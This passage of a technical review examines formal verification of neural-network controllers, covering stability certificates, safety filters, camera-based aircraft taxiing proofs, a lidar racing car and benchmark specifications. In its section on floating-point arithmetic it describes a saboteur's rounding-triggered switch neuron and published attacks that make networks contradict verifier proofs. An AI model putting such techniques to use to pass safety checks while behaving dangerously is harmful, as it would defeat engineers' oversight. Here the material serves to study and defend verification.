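- For a full quadrotor (twelve variables), they have no proof. More than a million simulated flights from the claimed region all reached the target, but longer searches often still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition.

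The violation in the last result shows that this V is not a valid certificate. The quadrotor's controller could still be safe, and another V might be a valid certificate. But the only remaining evidence that the controller is safe is statistical, the kind that testing could supply.

Removing the time limit therefore reduces the size of the systems that can be verified. Reachability tools have handled systems with as many as 72 variables over two seconds, but the largest system proved stable here has eight.

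### Random disturbances

If the disturbances are random, a gust may occasionally be strong enough to push V up, and no controller can prevent it. One can still ask that V should fall on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this to prove that a system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. They look for a function V, never negative, with three properties:

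1. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
2. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
3. From every other state outside the target with V no greater than 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is lower by at least some fixed amount.

V is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. One example is a gambler's money in an unfair casino. If the gambler arrives with £1 and can't borrow, the chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1%. In the same way, if V starts at 1 or less and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. Because V keeps falling by a fixed amount on average, the system can't avoid both the unsafe states and the target forever, so it reaches the target with probability at least 99%.

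The bound is often higher than the true chance of failure. Suppose V halves with probability 3/4 and doubles with probability 1/4 at each step, which lowers it by an eighth on average. If V starts at 1 and the unsafe states begin at 128, the theorem bounds the chance of failure at 1 in 128. Reaching 128 takes seven more doublings than halvings, and the true chance of that ever happening is (1/3)⁷, or 1 in 2,187.

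High probabilities are difficult to verify because they require a steep V. To verify a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. The verifier checks V at the points of a grid and uses a limit on its steepness to cover the states in between, so a steep V needs a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this and a better estimate of steepness, they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a bound of the same form, 1 − 1/β, for systems on which noise acts continuously.

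Such a number is the probability of success if the plant's equations and the distribution of the noise are exactly as stated, so it would be a mistake to copy it into a safety case as the developer's confidence. If there is a 1% chance that they are badly wrong, the developer can't claim much more than 99%, however high the certified probability is.

### Shields and safety filters

Each certificate so far applies to only one controller, and a developer who retrains that controller has to redo the proof. A safety filter, or shield, avoids this. It sits between the controller and the plant, lets safe commands through and replaces the others. The theorem is about the filter and the plant, and holds for any controller behind the filter.

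For the plant x′ = 1.2x + u, suppose the safe states are those with |x| ≤ 2. The filter passes a command if it keeps x′ in that range, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. The proof only has to show that such a command always exists. The worst case is x = 2, where u must be −0.4 or lower, and the motor can supply −0.5. So x stays between −2 and 2 forever, whatever the controller does. The proof assumes nothing about the controller, which could be a network with a billion parameters or a random number generator. The release program that requires two signatures, in the earlier example of a coding agent, has a similar role.

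The general version of this argument uses a control barrier function, which is a function h for which every safe state has at least one permitted command that satisfies the barrier condition. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the verifier only needs to check the extreme commands, such as full braking and full acceleration. Žikelić and colleagues describe other designs that keep a simple backup controller and switch to it whenever the main one might break a safety constraint. For cruise control, the backup could be full braking.

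Some shields for random systems give only a statistical guarantee for each action, so the overall guarantee weakens as the number of actions grows. If each action is safe with a probability of 99.9%, the guarantee for 1,000 actions in a row is about 37%.

A filter also reduces performance, because it blocks everything that can't be shown to be safe. If the engineer knows only that the plant's growth factor is between 1.2 and 1.32, no filter can guarantee |x| ≤ 2, since the motor might be too weak at x = 2. A limit of 1.5 works for the whole range, but it rules out every state from 1.5 to 2.5, even if the true factor is 1.2 and the motor could have recovered from nearly all of them. A task that requires x = 1.8 becomes impossible. The filter also doesn't make a bad controller useful. A controller that always pushes upwards would stay safe, but it would remain at the limit for ever without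 doing anything useful.

The filter depends on its model as much as a certificate does. If its model uses a factor of 1.2 but the true factor is 1.32, then at x = 2 the filter calculates that −0.4 is enough, and x moves to 2.24. The motor can't bring x back from there, even at full strength.

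## Do the proofs hold for real sensors, real arithmetic and real machines?

Most of the proofs give the controller the exact state, or sensor readings that follow an exact formula. They also assume that the network calculates without rounding and that equations describe the machine accurately. Researchers have tested these assumptions. Rounding seems to matter mainly when somebody deliberately exploits it, but faulty sensor readings made a small racing car with verified controllers crash in 18 of 20 runs.

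### Pictures that have no formula

A proof about a camera-based controller needs a definition of the pictures the controller might receive. Suppose an aircraft is 2 metres left of a runway's centre line and pointing 5 degrees to the right. The possible pictures include ones in sun and rain, with and without skid marks, and nobody can write a formula that covers them all. A robustness radius around one photograph doesn't help much, because it covers only tiny changes to each pixel, and those won't turn a dry runway into a wet one.

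One answer is to replace the camera with a second neural network that draws pictures, like the image generator in the LinearizeNN benchmark. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The controller's network reads a grey picture of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing, and estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

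φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Besides p and θ, the generator takes two other numbers, which mainly capture the aircraft's position along the runway, and this determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The team trained the generator on 10,000 simulator pictures from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. Joining it to the controller's network gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough for existing verification tools to handle.

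The proof divides the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angles that the joined network could produce, and the equations for the aircraft's motion then give every cell the aircraft could enter next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway unless it starts near an edge and points outwards, in which case the analysis is inconclusive. The proof also computes the set of states the aircraft could reach from anywhere on the runway with an initial heading error of up to 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, this set has shrunk to a small region near the centre line and no longer changes, so the result holds at all later times.

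Again, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. To measure what was missing, Sydney Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training picture was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. For the generator they used, the worst match had a runway edge at a slightly wrong angle. Another generator had apparently learned to produce only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator could have been mathematically correct, but it would not have covered any picture with a dash in it.

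Even when a real picture closely matches a generated one, the guarantee may not extend to it, because the controller might react strongly to a small difference. If the controller's robustness radius is larger than the distance to the nearest generated picture, its output is at least close to one the proof covers, but this can only be checked for pictures that somebody has collected. The researchers also have some choice about which generated pictures to include. Here they restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, instead of −1 and 1, because the generator often drew strange artefacts near the limits. This removed 36% of the combinations the generator had trained on but made little difference to how well it matched the training pictures.

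The pictures used in the verification were also very small, at 128 numbers each. Cai, Fan and Bak point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that the originals were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers.

### Braking for an obstacle

More recently, researchers have tried to make the generated pictures more realistic and easier to analyse. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. An engineer can then see which conditions a proof covers, which is impossible when the extra inputs are numbers with no particular meaning.

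In the main test, a simulated car must stop before it hits an obstacle, using pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells.

| Pictures | Verification method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, older generator | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
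| Grey, older generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The share of falsified cells understates how well the controller performs. The method falsified 35% of the cells, but no controller could have stopped in time from about 32% of the starting states. Full braking in this model is about 7.9 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop.

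The complete result in the second row is for the less realistic pictures. On a standard measure of how well a picture preserves the structure of a scene, where 1 is a perfect match, the older grey generator scores 0.449, the new grey one 0.713 and the new colour one 0.823. But the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the colour generator's 1,825 undecided cells, and estimated that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

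There is also a trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification for the network that processes the images. The colour result uses a network with 98,000 parameters, whose distance estimates are off by 0.38 metres on average. A larger network, with 1.73 million parameters and a different design, is off by only 0.17 metres. In about 10 GPU-hours, the team verified 120 cells with the smaller network and 10 with the larger. A developer who wants a complete proof may therefore have to choose the less accurate network.

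Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects a generator to the camera it replaces. A better generator makes a proof more relevant, but the evidence that a generator is good enough still comes from comparing samples.

### Replacing the camera with error rates

Another approach leaves out pictures altogether. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. With 24 layers and colour input pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, it is much larger than the network in the Cessna study.

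The team ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures for which the true position and heading were known, and counted its mistakes. They sorted headings into three classes:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers distance from the centre line. Together the tables replace the camera and the network with a random process. A tool called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the network no longer affects the calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

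The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With a probability of about 27%, the controller turns it right, usually because TaxiNet has read the heading as left. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. With a probability of about 3.7%, further misreadings make the controller turn right again, which the model counts as going past 35 degrees. The chance of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. It is this high after two steps partly because the model is so crude that a single turn moves the aircraft from one heading class to the next.

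The calculation also treats every picture as an independent draw. Consecutive pictures from a real camera share the same sunlight and wet tarmac, so a misreading is likely to repeat. The same problem affects a check that the team added, which rejects about 18% of pictures as unreliable and takes a new picture after each rejection. If the rejections were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about 1 in 30 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten.

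The model also gives a probability of zero to any mistake that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified any of the 398 pictures taken far to the left of the line as being to the right. But this shows only that the rate of that mistake is probably below about 0.75%, by the same 3/n rule as for the planted code changes. The team did calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but these left out transitions that never occurred in the data and became too slow to compute beyond four steps.

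Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes representative pictures and conditions that don't change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by using a separate set of error rates for each environmental condition. That should help with a change from sun to rain, if someone has collected pictures in both.

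A third method needs neither pictures nor probabilities. Lin and colleagues, who applied it to aircraft taxiing, assume only that the estimated state is within some fixed distance of the true one, and then look for the worst possible sequence of errors. The one-variable system from the previous section shows how this works. Near the target, the plant is x′ = 1.2x + u and the controller asks for u = −0.7x. If its reading of x is wrong by e, then

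x′ = 0.5x − 0.7e

and if e is never more than 0.1 in either direction, x settles within 0.14 of the target. It makes no difference whether the error comes from fog, a poor network or an attacker. The whole question is then whether the limit of 0.1 is right. A generous limit is more likely to be true, but makes the proof harder to obtain.

### When exact numbers become rounded ones

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a neuron computes

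100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

The exact value of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so a chip that does the addition first rounds the sum back to 100,000,000 and gets 0. A chip that does the subtraction first gets 1.

A saboteur could use this neuron as a switch that makes the network behave safely when the neuron outputs 1 and dangerously when it outputs 0. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers would calculate exactly 1, without rounding, and prove the network safe. The proof would be correct for the network as a mathematical function but wrong for the network running on the chip.

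Rounding can also undermine proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked proofs from MIPVerify, a tool that is complete in theory. Their networks classified handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The attack has three steps:

1. Dim a picture until the network is only just robust to small changes, according to the verifier.
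2. Within the range of changes the verifier has declared safe, find the picture that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Add tiny random changes, staying within the range, until the network running on a real computer gives a different answer.

Researchers tried 32 pictures from each of two datasets on five standard ways of running the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a picture that contradicted the proof. All five ways of running the network failed at least once. The worst, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. A network's output therefore depends on how it is run as well as on its stored weights.

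These pictures were chosen to be as close to the edge as possible. The search always succeeded when the classifier's margin was below about a millionth, and the largest margin it overcame was about 0.0003. Many controllers have much larger margins, so rounding is unlikely to make them fail. Even the 2% over-approximation that spoiled the spacecraft docking proof is far larger than ordinary rounding errors.

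The danger is greater when an attacker supplies the network. CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the edge cases among the digits, so its loose bounds prevented false claims there. But Jia and Rinard then built a network to mislead it, and found inputs that contradicted its proof on all five implementations. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also constructed networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier calculated. How strongly a proof supports a safety case therefore depends partly on where the network came from.

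### Sound rounding and checkable proofs

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With two decimal places, a third lies between 0.33 and 0.34, so three thirds add up to between 0.99 and 1.02, which correctly includes 1. Rounding this way is sounder than leaving a safety margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject such margins because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. The rounded bounds must still allow for how the deployed network does its arithmetic, so a new chip or a faster algorithm can invalidate them.

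Some tools already account for rounding errors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT, one of the tools in the open-loop competition, is designed to keep its bounds sound in floating-point arithmetic.

Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can't affect it. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005. A computed value of 0.3700002 must then stand for 0.37, and rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Networks that use only whole numbers or very coarse steps avoid the problem this way. For a small controller this looks like the most practical solution, though the developer has to train and verify the coarser network.

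None of this protects against an ordinary bug in the verifier. One defence is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1, and the claim that y is at most 1.5. When the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, the verifier could record:

- y − x = 0, from the network;
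- x ≤ 1, from the permitted inputs;
- adding these gives y ≤ 1, so y can't be above 1.5.

The checker only has to add the lines, which it can do with exact fractions. Whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some way of multiplying and adding them produces a contradiction. A proof with a million cases therefore needs a million of these short records, which are hard to find but easy to check, plus confirmation that the cases cover every input.

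Such a check would have caught the error in the aircraft proof that skipped part of its box. It would not catch the sabotaged neuron, because the proof in that case is correct for exact arithmetic. Sound rounding addresses that problem, so a careful developer would want it as well as checkable proofs.

The organisers of the open-loop competition run each counterexample through a standard program to confirm the violation, but they have no equivalent test for a proof.

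### A racing car in a corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, took a more direct approach and put verified controllers in a real car. The car, called F1/10, steers by lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each laser ray in a fan. It ran at up to about 2.4 metres per second through a corridor with a right-angled turn.

The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor. The team trained 12 controllers that used 21 lidar rays, six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with another, TD3. Each controller had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

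The tool, Verisig, had to split the starting range into 40 or 100 slices, and each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. The neural network accounted for only about a tenth of that time. Most of it went on the plant, especially the lidar, because a small change in the car's position can make a ray hit a different wall. Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers. With 41 rays it almost finished one more proof, and with 61 it finished none. The real lidar has 1,081 rays.

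The team then ran each controller in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Training algorithm | Proof? | Controllers | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Yes | 2 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| DDPG | No | 4 | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Yes | 5 | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
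| TD3 | No | 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Of the 120 runs with reflective surfaces covered, 11 ended in a crash, compared with 44 of the 120 with them uncovered. The main cause was the lidar. When a laser ray bounces off a reflective surface, the sensor may receive nothing back and report open space where there is a wall. Some of these faults remained even after the team covered the surfaces. The model used in the proofs had no such faults because it calculated every ray exactly from the geometry of the corridor.

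With the corridor's surfaces covered, the verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs (9%) and the ones without a proof in 5 of 50 (10%). This is weak support for Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered corridor. The comparison also isn't a fair test of verification, because Verisig may have run out of time on the controllers without a proof. The covered runs do show that the model was reasonably accurate when the lidar worked.

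With the surfaces uncovered, the training algorithm predicted crashes far better than the proof did. The two verified DDPG controllers did worse than the unverified ones, though two are too few to conclude much. The difficulty of obtaining the proof may have been more informative than its result. Both verified DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, while slices of 0.5 centimetres were fine enough for all five verified TD3 controllers. Needing finer slices suggests that a controller reacts sharply to small changes in its inputs, which may make it more vulnerable to a large change such as a missing lidar ray.

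The team also reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. One of the verified DDPG controllers was then safe in only 24% of runs, and one of the verified TD3 controllers in 83%. A sensor model that included missing rays could have exposed the problem before anyone drove the car. The team tried to train a controller that could handle the faults, but the algorithms they had were not good enough.

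Later work on the same car added errors to the sensor model. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to each ray separately, which models reflections poorly because they make several rays fail together and by a large amount. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models reflections more closely by using real scans and treating the reflected rays as adversarial.

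### What a running system can check

The assumption about arithmetic is the easiest of these to test. An engineer can record the inputs a controller receives, repeat the calculations with more digits and see whether any decision changes. If the controller uses whole-number arithmetic, the engineer can determine this before the system is switched on.

A running system can also test its plant model by comparing each prediction with what happens next. In the one-variable example, the model predicts that x will go from 1 to 0.7. If the true growth factor is 1.32 instead of 1.2, x goes to 0.82, and the system can detect the error while it still has ample room to recover. At x = 2, the same error in the growth factor would show up only after the system could no longer recover. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the system starts well inside its safe region. It can't show that a motor will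 still be as strong next month, and it can't detect changes that happen between measurements. The timing of the real control loop also has to match the timing assumed in the proof, as with the pendulum that was safe only under sampled control.

Sensor errors are harder to detect, because the monitor usually relies on the same sensors. A second sensor of a different kind can reveal some errors. If the generator has physical inputs, the monitor can also check whether the current lighting is within the range that the proof covers. But missing rays can make a lidar scan look just like a scan of a real opening.

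No test in operation can establish that the pictures, error limits or probabilities a proof relies on will cover conditions the system has yet to meet. Developers can narrow those conditions by restricting where the system runs, as Ivanov and colleagues did by covering the reflective surfaces. That removed three quarters of the crashes, but six of the remaining 11 were by controllers with a proof.

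## Where did the specifications come from?

Somebody has to decide that two aircraft 100 feet apart are too close, or that a car needs a gap of 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. A verification tool doesn't check whether such numbers are well chosen, and its proof is just as valid if they aren't. Most of the numbers in this literature come from researchers who needed a test problem. A few, including those for ACAS Xu, have a longer engineering history.

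### Properties read off an older system

Katz and colleagues don't say who wrote the ten ACAS Xu properties. But two of the paper's five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped develop the networks, and Kochenderfer had also worked on the collision avoidance system the networks imitate. The team wanted to show that the networks avoid unnecessary turns, give consistent advice within each region, and don't order strong turns when the aircraft are a long way from reaching the same altitude.

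The lookup table was the standard of correctness. Its designers had computed it by weighing the risk of collision against the harm of unnecessary alerts. The fault that property 8 exposed, for example, was a disagreement between the network and the table. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to check a compressed copy, but it can't reveal a fault in the original. If the table gave bad advice somewhere and a property described that advice, a network that reproduced the table accurately would satisfy the property.

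Properties 5 and 6 may have come from a picture. The paper includes a map of the best advice for each position of the intruder in a head-on encounter, when the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at the same altitude. Both properties concern the network for exactly that case, and an intruder on almost exactly that heading. In words, property 6 says that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formula is much narrower:

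12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000, |θ| ≥ 0.7, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592 ⟹ "clear" has the lowest score

The intruder must also be at least 40 degrees off to one side and flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. Less than 0.1% of possible headings fall in that range, so anyone who read only the verbal description would think Reluplex had proved far more than it did.

### Twelve benchmark specifications

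The closed-loop competition, ARCH-COMP, draws its problems from many sources. Sasaki and colleagues cite a source for every plant, but often not for the requirement. Souradeep Dutta and colleagues described the TORA cart and the unicycle in 2019. Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane described the two pendulums and the airplane for the 2020 competition, which included Sidrane's own tool, OVERT. VerticalCAS comes from Julian and Kochenderfer, and the docking task from Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues.

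The earlier *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) and *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) provide a baseline for seeing what has changed since.

| Benchmark | Source | Basis for the limits | Changed by 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | MathWorks documentation | Fixed distance plus a time gap | No |
| TORA | Dutta and colleagues | None given | No |
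| Unicycle | Dutta and colleagues | None given | No |
| VerticalCAS | Julian and Kochenderfer | Definition of a near mid-air collision | No, but tools may model one pilot response per step |
| Single pendulum | Maleki and Sidrane | None given | Largest starting angle cut from 1.2 to 1.175 |
| Double pendulum | Maleki and Sidrane | None given | Limits widened, for example from [−1, 1.7] to [−1.7, 2] |
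| Airplane | Maleki and Sidrane | None given | Sideways limit doubled from 0.5 to 1 |
| Attitude control | Requirement's author not named | None given | No |
| Quadrotor | Requirement's author not named | None given | No |
| Spacecraft docking | Ravaioli and colleagues | Speed limit that depends on the orbital rate | No |
| Navigation | Requirement's author not named | None given | Added after 2022 |
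| CartPole | Requirement's author not named | None given | Added after 2022 |

Sasaki and colleagues don't cite a hazard analysis or a safety standard for any of the 12. VerticalCAS comes closest, because aviation researchers use its definition of a near mid-air collision to assess collision avoidance systems.

A small change to the single pendulum's starting angles made its safety property provable. The property requires the pendulum's angle to be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. In 2022 the starting angle could be as large as 1.2 radians, and all four tools found a violation. By 2026 the largest starting angle was 1.4 degrees smaller, and three tools proved the property. With the original starting angles, OVERT analysed a version that moves in steps of 0.05 seconds and found that the pendulum could be outside the range at 0.5 seconds but not at any later step up to 2 seconds.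 Whether being one step late matters depends on the reason for the deadline, which none of the three reports gives.

This change makes sense for a competition, because a question that every tool can settle in under two seconds is a poor test of tools. In a safety case, the same change would look like fitting the requirement to the controller. The organisers don't always relax hard problems, though. They have kept the docking benchmark as it was in 2022, although no tool has ever fully verified it.

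The VerticalCAS requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. Some tools can't handle all of these efficiently, so the organisers allowed them to model only the middle choice or only the worst one. Even a proof for the worst choice doesn't establish the original requirement, because the network's next advice depends on where the aircraft is, and a choice that looks harmless now could lead to worse advice later.

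Some of the limits have little to do with what the controller is for. The double pendulum's stated goal is to stay upright, but the version that tools verified lets both links lean 115 degrees from upright, which is below horizontal. TORA's controller should bring a cart to rest at its centre point, yet the target region in one of the two specifications requires the cart to be moving at a speed of 0.6 to 0.9. The airplane model sets mass, moments of inertia and gravity all to 1. The airplane may also start with its pitch angle exactly at the limit. JuliaReach's developers found in 2022 that it can cross the limit immediately, and they ignored that violation to get a less trivial result.

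These specifications are good enough for comparing tools, which is what the organisers wanted. But proving that a controller meets one of them gives almost no evidence about whether a real cart or aircraft would be safe.

Tool builders also influence which benchmarks the open-loop competition uses. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. This rule may favour problems the tools can already solve, although every benchmark proposed in 2025 got at least one vote and therefore counted in one of the two tracks.

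### Numbers from image research and from the law

A robustness proof must specify how much the input can change, and researchers often borrow this limit from image classification. A change of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's brightness range, is barely noticeable to people, so it is a sensible limit for studying how an attacker might fool a classifier undetected, but it isn't an estimate of how much rain or a dirty lens alters a camera's image.

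Using a single number causes more trouble when the inputs measure different things. On the internal scale that the ACAS Xu networks use, a change of 0.1 means 6,026 feet of distance, 36 degrees of bearing or 110 feet per second of the aircraft's own speed. A robustness radius of 0.1 treats these errors as equally likely, which they would not be with any real set of sensors. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable thresholds will have to be set individually for different inputs. The racing car in the previous section crashed because of a different kind of error, in which a few lidar readings were wrong by a very large amount and the rest were correct.

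Traffic law seems a more natural source for a car. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues wrote German motorway rules as logical formulas in 2020, so such rules can be made precise. But the law leaves out the numbers. If both cars brake to a standstill, the gap has to be at least

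v·t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v and w are the speeds of the following car and the lead car, b and c are their braking strengths, and t is the follower's reaction time. Take 30 and 32 metres per second, as in the cruise control benchmark. If both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower reacts in 0.3 seconds, a gap of 1.25 metres is enough. If the follower brakes at only 6 and takes a full second to react, it needs 41 metres. The benchmark asks for 52.

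All three figures are defensible readings of the same legal sentence. The engineer still has to justify the reaction time and the braking strengths, and a proof does not help with that.

### Formulas, data and language models

Roboticists often write requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to both offices, never visit the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. For office 1, the first requirement is written □◇O₁, which means that at every moment another visit is still to come. A proof that covers only a finite period cannot establish this, because a robot that has visited the office a hundred times might never go back.

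The requirement about the conference room appears as

□C_busy ⇒ ¬C

By the usual rules for reading such formulas, "always" applies only to the part before the arrow. The formula then means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. The robot starts in the storage room, so it satisfies this formula even if it later walks in on every meeting. The formula they need is

□(C_busy ⇒ ¬C)

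The accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear, so a reader would hardly notice the missing brackets, but a verification tool would check the formula as written.

Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous quantities, adds time windows and numerical limits. The pendulum requirement becomes □[0.5, 1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1). The logic also scores each run by how far it is from breaking the rule, or how badly it breaks it. This score would have shown whether the pendulum missed its range by a little or a lot.

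Specifications can also come from data. *DeepSafe* (2017) groups labelled inputs into clusters, then uses a verifier to check whether the network gives the same answer throughout each cluster's region. These regions fit the data better than a fixed radius around an arbitrary point. However, the labels determine what counts as correct. If the labels came from the ACAS Xu table, for example, the specifications would inherit any mistakes in the table, just as the handwritten ones could.

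Language models can also draft formulas from a sentence of English. Researchers often score these drafts against a formula that a person wrote. The office example shows a weakness in this measure, since a model that put the brackets in the right place would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the published answer. High accuracy on single sentences may also not be enough. If a model gets each requirement right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 requirements in a list right only 36% of the time.

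An easy way to check a formula, whoever wrote it, is to ask for a few example runs that satisfy it. If a robot walks into a busy conference room in one of them, something is wrong with the formula. Sasaki and colleagues don't credit any of the 12 ARCH-COMP specifications to a language model.

### From feet to network inputs

Property 1 for ACAS Xu applies from an oddly precise distance of 55,947.691 feet. Before the distance enters the networks, the software subtracts 19,791.091 and divides the result by 60,261, which turns this limit into exactly 0.6. The property's two speed limits, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, likewise become 0.45 and −0.45. Somebody almost certainly chose the region in the networks' units and converted it to feet afterwards.

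Property 3 seems to have been converted in the opposite direction, from feet to the network's scaled inputs. Its distance range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes −0.3035 to −0.2986. If an engineer forgot the conversion and entered 1500, the tool would analyse an intruder more than 27,000 kilometres away. It might well return "verified", with no sign of the mistake.

A second source of error is that the specification files in the open-loop competition describe counterexamples. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, a tool proves a property by showing that no input fits the description in the file. For a classifier with ten classes, robustness fails if any of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the right one, so the file should join those nine conditions with "or". If the engineer writes "and" instead, a counterexample has to put all nine wrong classes ahead of the right one. That hardly ever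 happens, so the tool would "prove" robustness for networks that don't have it.

Researchers have paid less attention to these problems than to speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the field has prioritized efficient algorithms and treated support from programming languages as secondary or unimportant. Early work also kept the requirements simple. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, considers only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Many useful properties fit this form, but the docking speed limit doesn't, because it involves the square root of a sum of squares.

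Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke and colleagues designed a language called Vehicle to address what they call the embedding gap, the difference between the units people think in and the numbers a network takes as input. An engineer writes the requirement in feet and degrees and includes the conversion in the specification. Vehicle then generates the low-level queries for a verifier and translates any counterexample back into feet and degrees. It can also pass a verified property to a theorem prover, where the engineer can combine it with equations for the system being controlled. A wrong constant in the conversion would still give a wrong answer, but a reviewer would have one short definition to check instead of dozens of converted numbers.

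VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, works at a lower level. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. This version has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each statement means. A single specification can now refer to several networks, so an engineer can compare a network with its replacement or with a second copy of itself. Specifications can now also refer to hidden layers.

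The new version also distinguishes claims about floating-point numbers of a given precision from claims about approximate real numbers. This matters for the sabotaged neuron in the previous section, where the proof held for exact arithmetic but not for the arithmetic on the chip. If the specification states which arithmetic it uses, a reader can see what a proof covers, although the verifier still has to prove the claim, which is harder.

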